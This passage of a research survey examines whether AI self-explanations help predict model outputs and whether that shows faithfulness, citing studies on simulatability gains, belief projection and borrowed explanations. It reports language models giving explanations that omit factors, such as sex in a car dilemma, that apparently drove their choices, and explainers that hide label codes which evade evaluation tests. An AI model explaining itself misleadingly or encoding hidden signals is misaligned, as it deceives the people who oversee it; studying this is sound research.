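| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 0.18 | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 0.33 | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
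| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 0.27 | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

The NSG varied widely between datasets. It was 0.43 for predictions about diabetes but only 0.06 for the self-driving car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, it was significantly below zero for all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models.

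Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after seeing it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is somewhat too strong, because the count includes cases where the simulators would also have been wrong without the explanation.

In one of these cases, a car's brakes had failed. If the car continued ahead, it would hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerved, it would kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect the same choice, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after giving a similar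 explanation.

In both versions, the models chose the option that killed the men. This suggests that sex affected the choice, although neither explanation gave it as a reason. But each model answered each version only once, so random variation could also explain the choices.

Across the datasets, misleading explanations were not mainly about sensitive characteristics. When the models predicted whether breast cancer would return, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. When the models predicted income, a difference in race, sex or age had almost no effect on how often explanations misled.

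Explanations tended to help more when the model reported high confidence in its answer. The gain across all 18 models was 11.9 points at high confidence and 4.5 points at low confidence. This difference was consistent for the commercial models but not for the smaller public ones. The models rarely reported low confidence, and their high-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct.

Larger models did not always explain themselves better. The NSG rose with every increase in size in the Qwen family and tended to rise in the Gemma family, although the 4B Gemma model had the highest NSG of all. The commercial models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 more time to reason raised its NSG slightly, but giving GPT-5.2 more time made no clear difference.

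Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect of size in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, which used a different test. They asked ten models to make a small edit to a text that would change the model's own classification of it, then ran the model on the edited text. The success rate rose by about 12 points with each doubling in model size. The two results are compatible. Kalyvas and colleagues used only public models, from about one billion to just over 70 billion parameters, and the other study's clearest trend was also among public models. The tasks also differ, since a model could find an edit that works without being able to describe how it would treat other inputs.

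### Why the gains differ

These studies disagree partly because they used different test inputs. Within a set of patients' records, every record has the same few attributes, as in the census data from Hase and Bansal's experiment, so an explanation of the model's answer for one record can apply to the next. The answer to a follow-up question about bowling pins or bacon can depend on facts that aren't in the explanation.

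Mayne and colleagues got much smaller gains when they moved from records to written questions about social stereotypes, which a language model edited. The NSG fell from 0.36 to 0.09 for Qwen 3 32B and from 0.35 to 0.03 for Gemma 3 27B. The change of subject may explain the drop as well as the change of method does, since the self-driving car dilemmas, which also involve social judgements, had a low NSG too.

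Gains also depend on which mistakes simulators make without explanations. In the study of real records, simulators tended to predict that a changed record would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. The three weaker simulators made this mistake most often and gained the most from explanations. Some of the benefit therefore came from correcting this tendency, which people may not share.

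The format of the explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, compared several formats, with GPT-5 mini as the simulator. The models being explained had seven or eight billion parameters each and answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, the simulator saw the model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other.

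Some explanations came from a method that alters parts of the passage to find which sentence or word most affects the model's answer. The result was then either put into a fixed template or rewritten by another language model in more fluent prose. The table gives the gain in percentage points, counting only predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
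|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewriting of the influential sentence and word | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Rewriting may have removed useful details. In one example, the model had answered that Arthur Woolf patented an engine in 1805. The quoted sentence also mentioned a method Woolf had invented the year before, but the rewritten version left this out. A simulator predicting an answer about the earlier invention would have done better with the clumsier original.

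This example also shows that a quoted sentence can help without revealing anything about the model. The prompts printed in the paper don't include the Wikipedia passage, so a quotation gives the simulator text it would otherwise lack. Even randomly chosen sentences produced a gain of about 4.5 points for Llama. The influential sentence did much better, so the choice of sentence mattered too, but how much it helped depended on the simulator. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5 mini, the gain from the influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from chains of thought was still 17.9.

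Chains of thought can also give away answers. In one case that the paper presents as a success, the simulator had to predict when the model would say the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it predicted 1890. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Chains of thought from one model also helped simulators predict the other models, which suggests that much of their value came from information about the passage.

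Chains of thought may not keep their advantage in models that reason at length. The chains in the June study averaged only 31 to 36 words. Mayne and colleagues compared the Qwen 3 models' reasoning, which averaged 722 words, with the explanations those models gave to users, which averaged 135, and found that the explanations helped simulators more. The prompt had also asked the models to discuss how each piece of information influenced their decision and to list the most important factors, so the simulators didn't have to search for them.

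## Predicting the model or predicting the right answer

A simulator can score well without knowing anything about the explained model if the model is usually right and the simulator can do the same task. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 film reviews correctly. Someone who judges every review correctly and gives their own verdict as the prediction will match the classifier on those 90 and miss all ten of its mistakes. Someone who foresees five of the mistakes but wrongly expects five others will also score 90%, even though they know something about where the classifier fails.

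Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve the problem. If there are two labels, and the person's own mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then:

accuracy at predicting the model = a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m)

Here *a* is how often the person gets the task right, and *m* is how often the model does. When *m* is 0.9, a person who judges 70% of reviews correctly will predict 66% of the model's labels. If an explanation teaches them something about films and they now judge 80% correctly, they will predict 74% of the labels, a gain of eight points, without knowing any more about the model.

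### Balancing correct and incorrect outputs

If the model is right on exactly half of the test items, the formula gives 50% whatever the value of *a*, so skill at the task no longer helps. Hase and Bansal balanced their test this way. They also used equal numbers of positive and negative outputs, so that always guessing "positive" would score 50%. Before the test, they checked that participants understood the balancing.

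Balancing works less well when people and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose sarcasm misleads both, so a person correctly judges 95% of the reviews the model gets right but only 80% of those it gets wrong. If this person gives their own verdicts as predictions, they will match the model on 95% of the first group and 20% of the second, for a balanced score of 57.5%. A baseline above 50% may therefore reflect shared mistakes rather than knowledge of the model.

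What researchers balance also matters. Mayne and colleagues made sure their counterfactual inputs had a mix of true labels. This stops a simulator from succeeding by always giving the same answer, but a simulator that can do the task still has an advantage.

A test balanced by correctness no longer resembles ordinary use. Hase and Bansal's two classifiers were right about 81% and 83% of the time, so mistakes were roughly three times as common in the test as they would normally be. For a model that is right 99% of the time, researchers would need about 10,000 items to find 100 mistakes.

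Balancing the test can reverse which of two people scores higher. Someone who predicts the film-review classifier correctly on 75% of the reviews it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong would score 67.5% on a balanced test, while a perfect judge of reviews who ignores the classifier would score 50%. On ordinary reviews, the first person would score about 72% and the perfect judge 81%. Researchers can avoid choosing between balanced and ordinary tests by reporting accuracy separately for the model's correct and incorrect outputs, so that readers can work out the result for any mix.

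### Expecting a model to decide as people would

People seem to predict models by consulting their own judgement, a habit called belief projection. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues asked people which of two categories, such as "barn" or "flagpole", an image classifier had chosen for a photograph. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs. Someone who could identify every picture, and who assumed the classifier would agree with them, would predict all of its correct outputs and none of its mistakes, which is 33% of its outputs overall.

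One group of 76 people had no explanations, and another group of 66 saw saliency maps and example pictures from both categories. The last two rows of the table are new calculations that assume people would do just as well on each kind of output if the mix changed.

| Outputs to predict | No explanations | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's correct outputs | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier's mistakes | 32.5% | 44.0% |
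| All outputs in the test | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| If the classifier were right half the time | 58.9% | 61.4% |
| If the classifier were right 90% of the time | 80.0% | 75.4% |

Without explanations, people's predictions were closer to pure projection than to guessing. The explanations made people more willing to expect mistakes, so they predicted the classifier's mistakes more accurately and its correct answers slightly less accurately. With these figures, the explanations would raise people's overall prediction accuracy only for a classifier that is right less than about 64% of the time.

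The experiment can't distinguish people who expect the classifier to agree with them from people who expect it to be right. Yang and colleagues found that the gap in people's scores between correct outputs and mistakes was larger for familiar categories, as we would expect if people project their own judgments onto the classifier. But people who trust the classifier completely would also show a smaller gap for unfamiliar categories, because if they can't tell two breeds of terrier apart, they have to guess which one it chose.

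Three members of that team turned the idea into a mathematical theory. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start by expecting the AI to decide as they would, then compare its saliency map with the map they would have drawn themselves:

belief after seeing the map ∝ belief before × fit between the map and the person's own map for that label

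The fit falls exponentially as the two maps become less alike. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the AI called a picture a toaster rather than a quill. If the map fits their idea of a quill six times as well as their idea of a toaster, the probability they give to "quill" rises from 20% to (0.2 × 6) ÷ (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1), or 60%.

To test the theory, the researchers measured its parts separately. One group of 41 people predicted the AI's labels for 89 pictures without seeing its maps. In 73% of their predictions, they expected the AI to choose the correct label, although it had done so for only 30 of the pictures. Other people outlined the parts of each picture they thought mattered for each label. The researchers then used the theory and both sets of data to predict the answers of 46 people who did see the AI's maps. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy across pictures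 was 0.86. The starting beliefs alone account for some of that correlation, but adding the maps significantly improved the predictions.

The maps raised accuracy by about 14 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about three when the AI was right. On 33 of the 89 pictures, people did worse with the map than without it. If the theory is correct, the same saliency map can mean different things to different people, and an accurate map can mislead someone who would have drawn a similar one for the wrong label.

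People also carry over assumptions about which abilities go together. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements. People predicted whether the answer would be right rather than what it would be, so this isn't quite a simulation test.

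For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. When they did, they sometimes revised them in a way that would have been reasonable if a human had been answering. People who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident of a correct answer to an arithmetic problem, but Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, got the first right and the second wrong. It also got the players' positions right in one question about a soccer match and wrong in another with almost the same wording.

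Vafa and colleagues then trained a model to predict these human judgements and compared the predicted judgements with the performance of eight language models. When trusting a wrong answer and doubting a right one counted as equally bad, GPT-4 matched the predicted judgements best. When trusting a wrong answer counted as 99 times worse, GPT-4 matched them worst, though its score of 0.379 was only slightly below the best, 0.392. Seeing a capable model succeed apparently made people too confident about its other answers. All eight models are now old, and people's expectations may have changed with experience.

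*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people projected themselves onto generative AI as well. It cites Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), who found that people assume a language model will struggle with whatever people find difficult.

### What an explanation can add without intuition

If people rely this heavily on their own judgement, what could an explanation do for someone who had none? *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things a person might know about an input: the right answer, the model's output, and whether the two differ. It uses causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what, to work out which of these an explanation can help with.

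In the diagrams, the model and the input determine the output, and the explanation also comes from the model. A person's guesses depend on the input and on "task-specific intuitions", such as the belief that older people are less likely to be rearrested. Without an explanation, nothing connects this particular model to the person's guess. Showing the explanation creates a connection:

model's output ← model → explanation → person's guess

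Two theorems follow. The first is that an explanation can improve people's predictions of the model even if they have no intuitions about the task. The second is that once people have seen the model's output, an explanation derived only from the model can't help them work out the right answer, or notice that the model is wrong, unless they have intuitions about the task. The explanation only adds information about the model, and the output is already the model's best estimate of the answer, so people without such intuitions can do no better than accept it.

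Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of characters with the sports category and can use that to predict the model's output on other articles. It learns nothing about what sport is, so it can't tell when the model has put an article in the wrong category.

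The paper's main claim, that explanations need human intuition, therefore applies to judging whether a model is right but not to predicting its output. Researchers can remove task knowledge, for instance by naming variables with letters, and still measure what people learn about the model.

The theorems describe what a perfectly rational reader could gain, not how much real people do gain. The second theorem is also nearly true by definition, because anyone who can use an explanation to catch a mistake has, in the paper's terms, a relevant intuition. It stops applying if the explanation includes information from elsewhere. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest stating that a detector of fake hotel reviews is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important word, which is information even the alien could use.

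Their experiment tested how intuitions affect agreement with a model. They asked 242 people whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, an AI's answer, and a highlight on whichever attribute had supposedly mattered more. The researchers had invented the answers and highlights. The 136 participants who saw the attributes' real names agreed with the AI 54.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the 106 who saw only the labels "feature A" and "feature B".

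Seventy of those 136 believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with the AI 90.7% of the time when its answer and highlight both fitted these beliefs. When the answers were the same but the highlight was on age and pointed the other way, agreement fell to 83.6%. Only the explanation had changed in the AI's advice, so it must account for the seven-point difference. When the answer went against their beliefs, they agreed no more than 25% of the time, whether or not the highlight was on education.

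Participants could see the AI's answer throughout, so the experiment doesn't test whether explanations help people predict a model. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't directly test their theorems. The experiment does show that people judge an explanation partly by whether it agrees with what they already believe.

### When intuition is part of understanding

An explanation for people has to rely on what they already know, and using this knowledge is part of understanding a model when it helps someone apply the explanation. In the example from Hase and Bansal where an edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers", a reader needed to know that both words are negative to use the weight on "sucks". Similarly, someone needs to recognise snow to use a map that highlights the snow behind a husky.

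Readers can also use intuition instead of the explanation. A reader who predicts "positive" because they would enjoy the film would make the same prediction whatever the explanation contained. When the model is right, this produces the same answers as using intuition to apply the explanation, but the answers can differ when the model is wrong. A reader applying an accurate explanation should foresee some of the model's mistakes, and should change their predictions when the explanation changes.

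People can still sensibly predict that a model will give the answer they think is right. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the task can predict most of its outputs this way. Popowski and colleagues' participants did best at predicting algorithms that applied a familiar concept much as people do. The strategy is good enough for someone who only needs accurate predictions, but it doesn't help someone whose job is to catch the model's errors, and the explanation deserves no credit for the accuracy.

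Intuition can also lead people to dismiss an accurate explanation. In one widely used collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake, though most people would think it irrelevant. Crowd workers wrote the fake reviews about Chicago hotels they hadn't stayed in, and people inventing a visit tend to name the city rather than details such as the street. Readers who trust an explanation that highlights "Chicago", despite their intuition, will predict the fake-review detector better and also learn something about fake reviews.

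### Explanations borrowed from other models

Balancing accounts for what the simulator knows about the task, but an explanation can also add task knowledge. One way to check whether an explanation contains information about a particular model is to replace it with another model's explanation of the same answer.

Mayne and colleagues did this in their study of self-explanations, using the three strongest models in each of five families. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The simulators also came from other families. The table shows the NSG with each kind of explanation and the 95% confidence interval for the difference.

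| Explained models | NSG, own explanations | NSG, borrowed explanations | Advantage of own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 | 0.030 (0.021 to 0.038) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 | 0.017 (0.009 to 0.026) |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 | 0.043 (0.035 to 0.050) |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.023 (0.016 to 0.029) |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 | 0.027 (0.018 to 0.036) |

Models' own explanations helped more in every model family, but explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the gain. If simulators were right about 72% of the time without explanations, the advantage of using a model's own explanations is between half a percentage point and just over one percentage point of accuracy.

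If two models both predict that an employee will leave because she joined recently, an accurate explanation of one is also accurate for the other. The shared gain therefore doesn't mean that about 90% of an explanation is irrelevant to the model. But some of that gain may have come from correcting the simulators' tendency to expect too many changes of answer, which any sensible explanation might have done.

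Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. They note that some of it may come from the reasoning a model writes before answering, which the other models were not given. The Gemma models, which don't write out such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, but its interval still excludes zero.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar swap using chains of thought. Llama's chains raised a simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting Mistral or Qwen. The second gain was smaller partly because chains of thought helped less with Mistral and Qwen, whose own chains raised accuracy by an average of only 20.3 points. Llama's chains therefore produced about 90% of the gain that those models' own chains did, much as in Mayne and colleagues'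 study.

Karvonen and colleagues compared models as predictors instead of exchanging explanations. In August 2026 they reported training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained each model once on 23,944 examples about itself and once on the same number about the other. If a model can draw on information about itself that outsiders lack, it should predict itself better than an outsider with the same training. But for both models, the outsider predicted as well as the self-trained model, on about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions each.

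Training a model on its own behaviour also changes it slightly, so by the end it is predicting an earlier version of itself. This probably doesn't explain the result, because Qwen predicted no better when the researchers added a training penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.

These findings are compatible because the outside models had different amounts of information. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the outside model had to infer the reasons for an answer from one input and the answer itself. That one example could not show that the model being explained gives unusual weight to overtime, for instance, but the model's own explanation might include this. Karvonen and colleagues' outside model had thousands of examples of the other model's behaviour, from which it could learn such habits. A model's own explanation can therefore contain facts about that model that an outside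 model can't infer from a single answer, even if it could learn them from enough examples.

The advantage may also have been too small for the later study to detect. With 1,500 questions and an accuracy of around 70%, the margin of error on a single score is more than two percentage points, and Mayne and colleagues found an advantage of only about one. The studies also differed in that one used explanations from much larger models about decisions on similar records, while the other used yes-or-no predictions from small models about odd behaviour in varied conversations.

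Earlier research on self-prediction is just as divided. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study by Belinda Li and others that found a self-advantage with the same two models, on a narrower task about hints planted in questions. Felix Binder and others had found none on a task of that kind with different models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that on a varied task a model must first learn its own general habits, as an outsider would, before any private information can improve its predictions. If the second explanation is right, a self-advantage might appear with more training data.

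## Whether simulatability measures faithfulness

An explanation can contain information about a particular model and still misdescribe how that model reached its output. Researchers who use simulatability gains to measure faithfulness therefore need an argument that connects the two.

### The argument and its converse

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful explanation states what the model's decision depended on.
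2. Someone who knows what a decision depended on can better predict the model's decisions on similar inputs.
3. Faithful explanations therefore produce a simulatability gain.

The employee example from Mayne and colleagues fits this well. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would soon leave because she had joined recently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same prediction, but its explanation listed her low salary, junior post, age and education. All five AI simulators correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would expect the second, longer-serving employee to stay when they were given GPT-5.2's own explanation, but all five got this wrong when they were given Sonnet's instead.

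The second premise holds only if the simulator can use the explanation and would make mistakes without it. Even then, the argument shows only that a faithful explanation improves predictions. A metric of faithfulness also requires that improved predictions show the explanation is faithful, which follows only if a faithful explanation is the only thing that could have improved them.

In their survey of how researchers test faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg identified an assumption that would fill this gap. The model assumption, as they call it, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They presented it as an assumption researchers rely on and left evaluating it to later work.

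An explanation can help people predict a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. Suppose one program multiplies six by seven by adding seven six times, and another looks up the answer in a table. If both work for every pair of numbers, the explanation "it adds repeatedly" lets people predict both programs' outputs perfectly, but it is faithful only to the first. A simulation test compares predictions with outputs, so the explanation would score equally well for both programs.

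The other half of the assumption, that the same process gives the same outputs, is safer. Jacovi and Goldberg infer from it that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. A clear failure to predict the model is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation than success is for it, provided the simulator applied the explanation correctly.

### What researchers take a gain to show

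For Jacovi and Goldberg, faithfulness concerns the process behind an output. They describe forward simulation as a way to measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation reproduces a model's decisions. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from how well people do a task with explanations. Their example is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would get better at judging when to trust the system, although the highlights have nothing to do with its decisions. Such highlights could also improve people's predictions in a simulation test with two labels, because anyone who knew the right answer and saw highlighted punctuation could predict that the system had chosen the other label.

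In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues call simulatability "a special case of faithfulness". They note that researchers usually test faithfulness by training a model to predict outputs from explanations, whereas simulatability requires the predictor to be a person. If faithfulness means successful prediction, an explanation that lets people predict a model is faithful almost by definition. But this meaning leaves out the process that Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind, and the multiplication explanation would count as faithful to both programs.

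Mayne and colleagues use prediction as their criterion for faithfulness. Their stated principle is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related outputs. They also rely on the converse, that an explanation that helps prediction is faithful, when they describe an NSG of 1 as perfect faithfulness. They defend this by noting that methods such as LIME also choose explanations for how well they predict the model.

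The small advantage of a model's own explanations over borrowed ones suggests that its own contain something specific to that model. But this information may not describe what caused the decision.

Hong and Roth claim only that explanations can be useful, and they state that an explanation can improve predictions even if it is a persuasive story made up afterwards. Usefulness is the safest interpretation of a gain in prediction. It is enough for someone who wants to predict a model on inputs like the ones tested, but not for someone who needs to know whether the model used race, as Rudin's arrest-data example showed. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also want researchers to study whether explanations help people act, but they argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

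### Gains without faithfulness

An explanation can cite a feature that always accompanies the real cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier with two parts. A selector picks words from a film review, and a predictor labels the review from those words alone. The review is "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector chooses a negative label because of "Iran", but it has learned to imitate highlights made by people, so it sends the predictor "disappointed". Researchers would usually call this highlight faithful, because the predictor saw nothing else. But replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the output positive, which no reader of the highlight would expect.

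Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an accurate account of a model's steps isn't enough, because people also attribute intentions to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution. For example, a reader may take highlighted words as a summary the model made before deciding, or as evidence for a decision it had already made. By their standard, an explanation should match the behaviour that people will infer from it. Simulation tests measure what readers come to expect, so they suit this standard, but only if the test inputs separate the cited feature from the real cause.

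Suppose a model predicts that low-paid employees will leave, but its explanation cites their junior posts. If all the junior employees in the records have low pay and nobody else does, a reader who believes the explanation will correctly predict the model's output for every record. To show that the explanation is wrong, an experimenter has to change an employee's post without changing the pay.

Researchers face the same choice with Shapley values, the method behind SHAP. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right version depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the data. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), breaking the links between features gives credit only to those the model uses. However, *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that some of the resulting inputs lie far outside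 the training data.

Mayne and colleagues use real records, which avoids describing impossible patients but preserves the correlations that can hide an explanation's errors. A study could use both real records and records edited to separate correlated features, and report the results for each.

An explanation can also encode the output. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together, on pictures of handwritten digits. They let the selector pass on only one pixel, and the predictor still identified 96% of the digits. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have classified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. They prove that one selected feature is enough for such a code when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features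 as labels.

Jacovi and Goldberg found signs of this in text. They trained a classifier on the positions of highlighted words without showing it the words. For one highlighting method, the classifier matched the explained model's label on 69% of film reviews, against 50% for guessing. They note that this doesn't prove that the explained model relied on the positions.

The remedies for label leakage also expose a code: researchers can hide the explanations of the test items or use counterfactual inputs.

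Jethani and colleagues proposed the EVAL-X test for cases where the explanation has to stay visible. It trains an evaluator on inputs with randomly hidden features, so the evaluator cannot learn the selector's code. But *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to evade this test. The researchers chose words using only the explained model's labels and how strongly each word was associated with each label. With ten words per film review, these explanations scored 83.7%, high enough that EVAL-X did not detect the code.

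Puli and colleagues (2024) prove in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* that EVAL-X and two other scores don't reliably rank explanations without a code above those with one. They developed a score that does, and used it to find codes in a language model's explanations of film reviews, even though they had prompted the model to avoid codes.

Hiding class names from AI simulators leaves a similar loophole, because an explanation can help just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues recommend using their fake explanation, which only names the classes, as a baseline for real methods to beat. They warn that also hiding the names in explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since synonyms could reveal them.

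### Faithfulness without gains

A complete and true explanation can be too long for people to use. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw parameters, which reproduce every output but mean nothing to a person. People given the parameters would predict the model no better, and they might do worse if the numbers distracted them, as in the apartment study. To find out whether length is the problem, researchers can give the same explanation to people and to a program that can do the calculation. If the program predicts the model perfectly and people don't improve, the explanation is accurate but people can't use it.

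The result of any such test depends on the simulator. Sia and colleagues object that the same explanation of the same model could receive a different faithfulness score if researchers changed the simulator. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the size of the gain varied between the five simulators, but they produced similar rankings of which models explained themselves best, with a coefficient of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rankings of models may therefore be more dependable than any single gain.

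Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested explanations without a reader. In one test, of a kind Kalyvas and colleagues later used, a model edits a text to change its own answer. For example, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant, then replaced the biology degree on the résumé with one in computer science. It accepted the edited résumé in a new chat, so the explanation passed.

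In another version, the model blanks out the words it needs for its answer, and the explanation passes if the model can't classify what remains. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass by blanking out the whole text, although they didn't see this happen. A test without human readers can't detect that such an explanation, though true, would be useless to people.

A short, true explanation can also fail to improve predictions because simulators already predict the model correctly. Some follow-up questions in Hong and Roth's study were so close to the original that students expected the same answer before reading any explanation. One student wrote that the explanation, which mentioned that the National Zoo in Washington doesn't currently keep harbour seals, just added support.

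One remedy is to include inputs that simulators tend to get wrong without explanations. One group should identify these inputs and another should take the test, because some of the first group's mistakes will be bad luck and would disappear on a second attempt. Another remedy is to ask simulators for probabilities. If an explanation raises a simulator's confidence in the correct output from 0.80 to 0.95, accuracy stays the same, but a score based on the logarithm of the probability improves by about 0.17.

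### Randomness in the model's answers

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues objected that common tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. The same model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. Its answer may also change when someone removes a comma, so the model may treat inputs differently even when they look alike to people. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that an explanation was unfaithful.

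They objected mainly to tests that delete or alter parts of the input. They excluded simulatability in a footnote, as a concept based on faithfulness and plausibility, but the objection also applies to it. If a model answers yes to a question 80% of the time, even the best simulator will be wrong 20% of the time.

Mayne and colleagues estimated how much randomness affects their scores by sampling many answers to every test question and calculating the ideal simulator's NSG. The ideal simulator's accuracy in the table is a new calculation from their figures.

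| Explained model | Accuracy with explanations | Accuracy of ideal simulator | Measured NSG | Best achievable NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.4% | about 94% | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.1% | about 97% | 34.9% | 91.0% |

Randomness accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect NSG and about a seventh of Gemma's. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the unfaithfulness they measured has another source.

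The rest of the shortfall may have causes other than unfaithfulness. The ideal simulator has the model's usual answer to every test question, and a short explanation of one decision could hardly convey all of those. A gap would also remain if the explanation were accurate but incomplete, or if the simulator misapplied it. Mayne and colleagues add that a perfectly faithful model's explanations would mention when it was undecided, and they never saw one that did.

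Sampling the same prompt repeatedly also doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. Mayne and colleagues tried three versions of their prompts with Qwen 3 32B on three datasets, and the NSG stayed between 26% and 30%. Many individual answers could still have changed without affecting this average.

### Why an average says little about the worst case

Suppose explanations raise simulators' accuracy from 72% to 82%, for an NSG of 0.36. If they instead misled simulators about every applicant from one small town, who make up 1% of cases, accuracy would fall only to about 81.2% and the NSG to 0.33. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's NSG ran from 0.32 to 0.37, so a study of that size could easily miss the difference.

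Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Some models had a clearly positive NSG overall but not on every dataset. Some scores on the self-driving car dilemmas were negative, and the intervals included zero for Qwen 3 0.6B on the employees dataset and Qwen 3 1.7B on the breast cancer dataset.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring faithfulness separately for each model and task, or for groups of similar inputs. People could then rely on explanations for the kinds of input where the evidence supports them. But each group needs enough test cases, and detecting rare failures takes many. To be 95% confident that explanations mislead in fewer than one case in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 randomly chosen cases with no failures. Even then, the result would apply only to inputs from the same source.

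## Training explanations to make a model predictable

An AI simulator can score thousands of explanations quickly, so developers can use simulatability as a training target as well as a test. They reward explanations that lead the simulator to correct predictions, and the explainer learns to produce more like them. But the reward doesn't depend on how an explanation helps. An explanation that only states the output will score perfectly if the simulator has to predict that same output. An explainer and a simulator that learn together can also develop a private code, such as highlighting a comma in every positive review and a full stop in every negative one. The simulator would then get every label right from highlights that are meaningless to people.

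### Explainers and simulators that learn together

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, trained an explainer together with a simple simulator called the layperson. The explainer picks a few words from a text, and the layperson uses them to guess a classifier's label. On SNLI, which consists of sentence pairs, the explainer picks words from the first sentence, and the layperson also sees all of the second. To discourage the explainer from using words as a code for the label, they barred it from picking 127 very common words and, by the end of training, showed it the classifier's output only 20% of the time. They then had people take the layperson's place on 200 texts from each dataset.

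| Source of the words | Film reviews, layperson model | Film reviews, people | SNLI, layperson model | SNLI, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
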